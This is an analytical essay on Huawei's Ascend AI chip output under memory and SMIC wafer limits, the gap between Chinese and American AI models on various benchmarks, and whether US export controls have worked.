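Prices suggest that memory is scarce. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The article attributes the increases at Huawei and other Chinese chip companies to the cost of HBM. Popa reports that Chinese buyers can pay several times the usual price for HBM through unofficial channels. Patel and colleagues also note that in trade talks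 China asked Washington to relax its HBM controls, but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

Making the chips in Epoch AI's forecast would take at most 11,000 wafers a month, compared with estimates of SMIC's advanced output that range from just under 20,000 to 60,000. This assumes that 80% of packages work and that, at the yields worked out earlier, a wafer provides about 50 good dies for the 950 or 14 for the 910C. The 1.07 million 950s would then take about 4,500 wafers a month. The 910Cs would take another 6,400 if SMIC made all their dies, though leftover TSMC dies would reduce this.

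Huawei's phones and Cambricon's chips could need another 10,000 or so wafers. If the lowest estimate of SMIC's output is right, that leaves hardly any to spare. Memory is clearly the tighter limit for chips that need HBM if the higher estimates are right.

The 950PR doesn't seem to need HBM, so if SMIC has spare wafers, Huawei should be able to make more than 750,000. Production may be limited because customers don't want more chips with slow memory, or because packaging or LPDDR is in short supply. Epoch AI acknowledges that packaging or logic dies could run short before HBM does, in which case its projections based on Chinese HBM would be upper limits.

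Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei went on to use it in the 950PR, which may make up half its chips. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, excluding the 950PR, is 750,000 chips, slightly fewer than in 2025. Patel and colleagues' prediction therefore seems about right for chips with HBM.

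### How SMIC's limit returns

More memory would let Huawei make more chips, but each one would still be much slower than Nvidia's. The 950 peaks at 2 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, compared with 13.5 for Nvidia's B300 and 35 for its newer Rubin chip. SMIC's less dense process is a large part of the reason.

Epoch AI separates the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two factors:

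output gap = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

By 2028 Nvidia's advantage in memory would be much smaller, but its chips would do nine times as much arithmetic for each gigabyte. Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would grow to nearly 1 million H100-equivalents, still about 1% of Nvidia's. The 2028 forecast is sensitive to how much memory Nvidia puts in its next chips, which is not yet settled.

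Huawei could get more computing power out of its memory by putting more logic in each chip. It plans to double performance in each of the next two generations, the 960 and 970. But the 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950, and Epoch AI expects the 970's process to be only about 20% denser, so most of the improvement will have to come from larger dies or more dies per package. A chip with twice the performance would need roughly twice the silicon, and each wafer would provide about the same computing power as before.

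If memory were unlimited, Huawei's output would depend on the number of wafers. At about 12.5 H100-equivalents per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month could provide 3 million H100-equivalents a year, and 60,000 could provide 9 million, before packaging losses. Unlimited memory could thus increase Huawei's output by a factor of three to ten. But even if Huawei took every advanced wafer SMIC could make, its output would be well below Nvidia's 23 million. Doubling the yield would double Huawei's potential output, so SMIC's progress in reducing defects matters as much as new factories.

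Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM. Those chips would need over 10 million dies, or 60,000 wafers a month at 14 good dies per wafer. That is all the advanced capacity they expected SMIC to have that year. They must have assumed a higher yield, but the wafer shortage would still return long before Huawei caught up with Nvidia.

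In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei could produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. At 12.5 H100-equivalents per wafer, that would take 80,000 to 120,000 SMIC wafers a month. Even the low end equals all the advanced capacity Patel and colleagues forecast for 2027, so SMIC would need more factories, better yields or both.

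Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has been getting networking chips and server processors for its systems from TSMC through shell companies. If that supply ended, SMIC might have to make those chips too, leaving fewer wafers for Ascends.

### The Ascend 960, nine months early

In April 2026, Huawei's slides still listed the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027 (Huawei, 2026). At its annual conference in September, the company split the chip into two versions and moved the first, the 960DT for decode and training, forward nine months to the first quarter of 2027. The 960PR, which emphasizes 4-bit arithmetic, will follow in the third quarter, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026). Huawei plans the 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029.

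ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory at 9.6 terabytes per second. The new chip is better for large models, but it worsens the memory shortage because each one needs twice as much memory as the largest 950DT and three times as much as the 96-gigabyte version. If the 960DT also has twice the 950's arithmetic speed, putting a fixed supply of HBM into 960DTs instead of 96-gigabyte 950DTs would reduce total computing power by a third.

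The earlier date is also hard to reconcile with the progress of Chinese HBM production. If memory wafers must be started five months before the chips are finished, chips finished in March 2027 would need wafers started by October 2026, when CXMT was still preparing to make limited quantities of HBM3E. Huawei may have another supplier, or the first shipments may be small.

Huawei acknowledged at the conference that it already can't meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia. That is ten times the allocation Liang mentioned in the leaked transcript, and half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. At 250,000 yuan each, they would cost about $6 billion.

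### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's longer-term answer to SMIC's limits is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two or more stacked layers of silicon. This fits more transistors into the same footprint and replaces some long wires with short vertical connections. The layers need far more connections than the solder bumps in HBM can provide, so Huawei plans to use hybrid bonding, which joins tiny copper pads directly.

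Huawei is starting with phone processors. According to Epoch AI, Huawei says that partly folding its 2026 Kirin chip increased transistor density by 54%, from 155 million to 238 million per square millimeter of footprint. Huawei also reports either a 13% higher top speed or 41% lower power use when the chip runs more slowly at a lower voltage.

AI chips are much harder to fold because they are larger and produce far more heat. At the defect rate that gives a phone die a 70% yield, an 800-square-millimeter die would yield 12%. If Huawei bonded untested dies in pairs, about half of the phone stacks would work, but only about 1% of the large ones would. Testing the dies first would avoid most of this loss, though bonding could still damage good dies.

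LogicFolding doesn't solve the wafer shortage either. A chip with two layers of logic needs about twice as much silicon as one with a single layer, apart from some savings on wiring circuits, so Huawei gets more computing power per package but not much more per wafer. A related plan to stack memory directly on logic could increase memory speed, because data would pass through the whole face of the die instead of only its edges, but Huawei would still need someone to make the memory.

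Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until the 990 in 2030. It hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 by stacking dies made on a 5 nm-class process. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, using a much denser TSMC process.

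## How far behind Chinese models are, and whether the export controls worked

In 2026 Huawei's AI chips will probably provide less than 4% as much new computing power as Nvidia's. Yet by most measures the best Chinese models are only about three to eight months behind the best American ones. Most of these estimates measure how long ago an American model first reached a Chinese model's score.

### How the gap is measured

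The longest record comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that it gives each model one capability score and each benchmark two numbers of its own. In its simplest form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the capability needed to score 50% on the benchmark, and s is how sharply scores rise around that point. This allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks.

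On this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Individual scores are much less exact than this average. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored 145.3, with a confidence interval from 139.8 to 153.2. That interval stretches from below the score of OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, to above that of GPT-5.2, from that December, so it covers more than ten months of American progress.

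The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method on individual questions and gives equal weight to five subject areas. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, in mathematics. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, and 46% to 79% on a set of unpublished abstract puzzles. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's June model performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

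CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, so it has some stake in the answer. But it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one of them.

Several measures cover only cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Zhipu's GLM-5.3 where the American frontier had been six to seven months earlier. A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in scores, because American models had improved so quickly at these tasks. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. According to The Decoder, the leading American models produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 produced none.

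*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a smaller and more recent figure, based on a progress index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368.

| Source | Chinese model | Tests | Months behind |
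|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | General | 7 on average (4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Artificial Analysis's progress index | About 3 |

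### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the gap depend most on the choice of tests. V4-Pro is about two months behind on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. The two rows for Kimi K3 in the table differ by a factor of three or more for the same reason. scaling01 notes that tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and prefers to call it a measure of everyday usefulness.

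Chinese models also tend to do worse on tests their developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post covering 17 benchmarks, found that open models (those whose parameters anyone can download) were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones. Developers can train for the kinds of question in a public test, and the questions themselves can end up in the training data. I therefore give more weight to CAISI's private tests than to the smallest figures in the table.

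The gap also depends on the end date used to measure it. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded the model's launch on October 23, 52 days after Fable 5.1 had reached its level. The gap is 64 days if measured to November 4, when Moonshot published the parameters, and 93 days if measured to December 3. Measured to the present, it will keep growing until a better Chinese model comes out.

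All these measures use public release dates, although American labs may have had equally good models in private for some time. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. Several of the measures also compare open models, whose parameters are published, with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is closed, while Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts about six months behind, is open.

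### Whether the gap is closing

Chinese models are less far behind than they were in 2024, when Chinese labs took ten to seventeen months to match GPT-4. It's much less clear that the gap has kept shrinking since.

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, found that the lag of open models on the Artificial Analysis index peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. The forum post on 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, with DeepSeek-R1. These results conflict less than they seem to, because R1 came out only weeks after V3 and was far better. A single release can halve a lag measured this way, so the trend depends largely on the starting point.

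Epoch AI's comparisons of open and closed models show no narrowing of the gap. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Open models have caught up somewhat in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the gap has broadly held since then.

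Forecasts depend on the index too. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's. scaling01 also expected Moonshot to take until late December to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April. Moonshot probably matched it about two months early, since Kimi K3.1 Pro scores above Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rated almost level with Mythos Preview.

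### Three readings of the controls

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the controls work and should stay. He looks mainly at total computing power and expects Huawei to fall further behind because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei can increase its output. SemiAnalysis's finding that Huawei depends on TSMC dies and foreign memory supports part of this argument.

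On this reading, Chinese models stayed close because the rules came late and had gaps. The A800 and H800 were on sale for a year, Samsung had a month to ship memory before the ban, and renting chips abroad was generally legal until November 2026. The argument's weakness is that its supporters can attribute any Chinese success to the latest loophole. But it can be tested in 2027, when Huawei's foreign stock should be gone and the new rental rule fully in force. If Beijing also keeps out the H200s in Hong Kong and the gap still doesn't widen, the argument will look much weaker.

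Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%, and that the rules had given Chinese rivals more determination and government support. Huang had a commercial interest in selling to China, but *Whack-a-Chip*, by Gupta and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion from Tencent's use of the H20. It argues that limits on hardware are futile because labs can adapt their software to weaker chips.

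Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, made a third argument in an interview with the *People's Daily* in June 2025. He conceded that a single Ascend chip was still a generation behind American ones, but said Huawei could make up for this with better mathematics and by clustering many chips.

### What Chinese labs would have built without controls

It is only possible to estimate roughly how many AI chips China would have without the export controls. In November 2023, Nvidia said that China and the other places affected by the new rules had recently provided 20% to 25% of its data-center revenue. If Chinese buyers had kept that share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, they would have 4 to 5 million. ChinaTalk estimates that they can actually use 2.8 million, including Chinese-made and rented chips.

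The Epoch estimates cited earlier can turn this shortfall into time. If the computing power behind leading models grows 4.6-fold a year and better algorithms make it three times as effective, the frontier advances by a factor of 13.8 a year. For two sides using the same algorithms:

lag in years = ln(ratio of computing power) / ln(13.8)

With 4 to 5 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.8 million, Chinese labs would then be about two to three months further ahead. If the controls had also stopped smuggling and foreign rentals, the labs would have only about 1.4 million, and the delay caused by the controls would grow to five or six months.

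This model is crude, because a country's total is a poor guide to how many chips any one lab can use for a single run, and capability also depends on data and talent. But it shows why a large hardware shortage can look small when measured in months. By the same formula, a seven-month lag corresponds to less than a quarter of the other side's computing power.

So the export controls probably delayed Chinese labs, and would have delayed them more if the rules had had fewer gaps. That fits McGuire's reading better than the claim that the controls had no effect, though the delay is modest.

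Huang's point about Huawei is harder to dismiss. Meituan spent almost three years making Chinese chips usable for training, and it would have had much less reason to do so if it could have bought Nvidia's best chips freely. That work improves Huawei's software for later customers. But Beijing now protects Huawei more than Washington does, because it has blocked the H20 and most H200s. Protection also can't raise Huawei's output much in the short term, since Huawei already has more orders than it can fill.

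### Where the shortage shows

Chinese developers have been fairly open about lacking chips, as Liang Wenfeng was in his 2024 remark about the embargo. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

Chinese labs also appear to train their models with less compute than the leading American labs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10^25, compared with 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and 5.0 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. The figures for Qwen3-Max and the two American models are speculative. In 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 each took only about 10^25 FLOP, or about half of GPT-4's estimated total.

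Shortages also affect how many users the labs can serve. Moonshot, for example, paused new subscriptions after Kimi K3. Prices are harder to interpret. CAISI found V4-Pro cheaper to use than OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Low prices don't prove that the companies have plenty of chips, because they could be accepting low profits to win customers.

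The effect on experiments may matter most, but outsiders can see little of it. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that American labs devoted enormous computing power to next-generation research, while his team used most of its own to meet existing demand. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at no more than 20%.

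Release schedules are another hint. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, observed that Chinese developers released only their lighter models between late July and late October, while American labs released several flagships in succession. 佘 describes the Chinese labs as short of both chips and money. American labs had also strengthened their defenses against distillation around that time, so a lack of chips alone can't explain the pause.

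Ren's argument is strongest for serving users, where the CloudMatrix 384 came close to Nvidia's older chips, and weaker for training sparse models, where Ascends were far behind. Clusters make up for slow chips by using more of them, so they don't help when chips are scarce.

### Who gains from efficiency

The best evidence for the adaptation argument is how little compute some good Chinese models needed. On Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2 Thinking scored within 2.4 points of Grok 4 using less than a hundredth of the training compute. Part of this difference is due to Grok 4's inefficiency, since GPT-5 also used far less compute than Grok 4 and scored higher.

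American labs can use the same methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 139.6. DeepSeek-R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 139.3. DeepSeek also published its methods in detail, so a competitor with more chips could apply them on a larger scale.

A follower has the advantage of seeing which approaches worked, and it may also be able to train on a leading model's answers (distillation). 佘 quotes an earlier statement from Moonshot that Kimi K3's gains came from new architecture and not from distillation. 佘 also points out that K3.1 Pro improved after American labs had tightened their defenses. That is some evidence that Chinese progress doesn't depend entirely on copying, although Moonshot could have collected useful answers before then.

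Better algorithms therefore undermine the export controls if the goal is to keep a particular capability out of China's reach, because the computing power needed for it falls every year. They don't obviously undermine the goal of keeping American labs ahead, because the side with more chips benefits from them too.

In cybersecurity, that second kind of protection can be short. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites CAISI's September finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open model in this field. Epoch AI reports that the model turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Anyone can now download GLM-5.3, and American models had reached its general level of cyber ability only six or seven months before it did.
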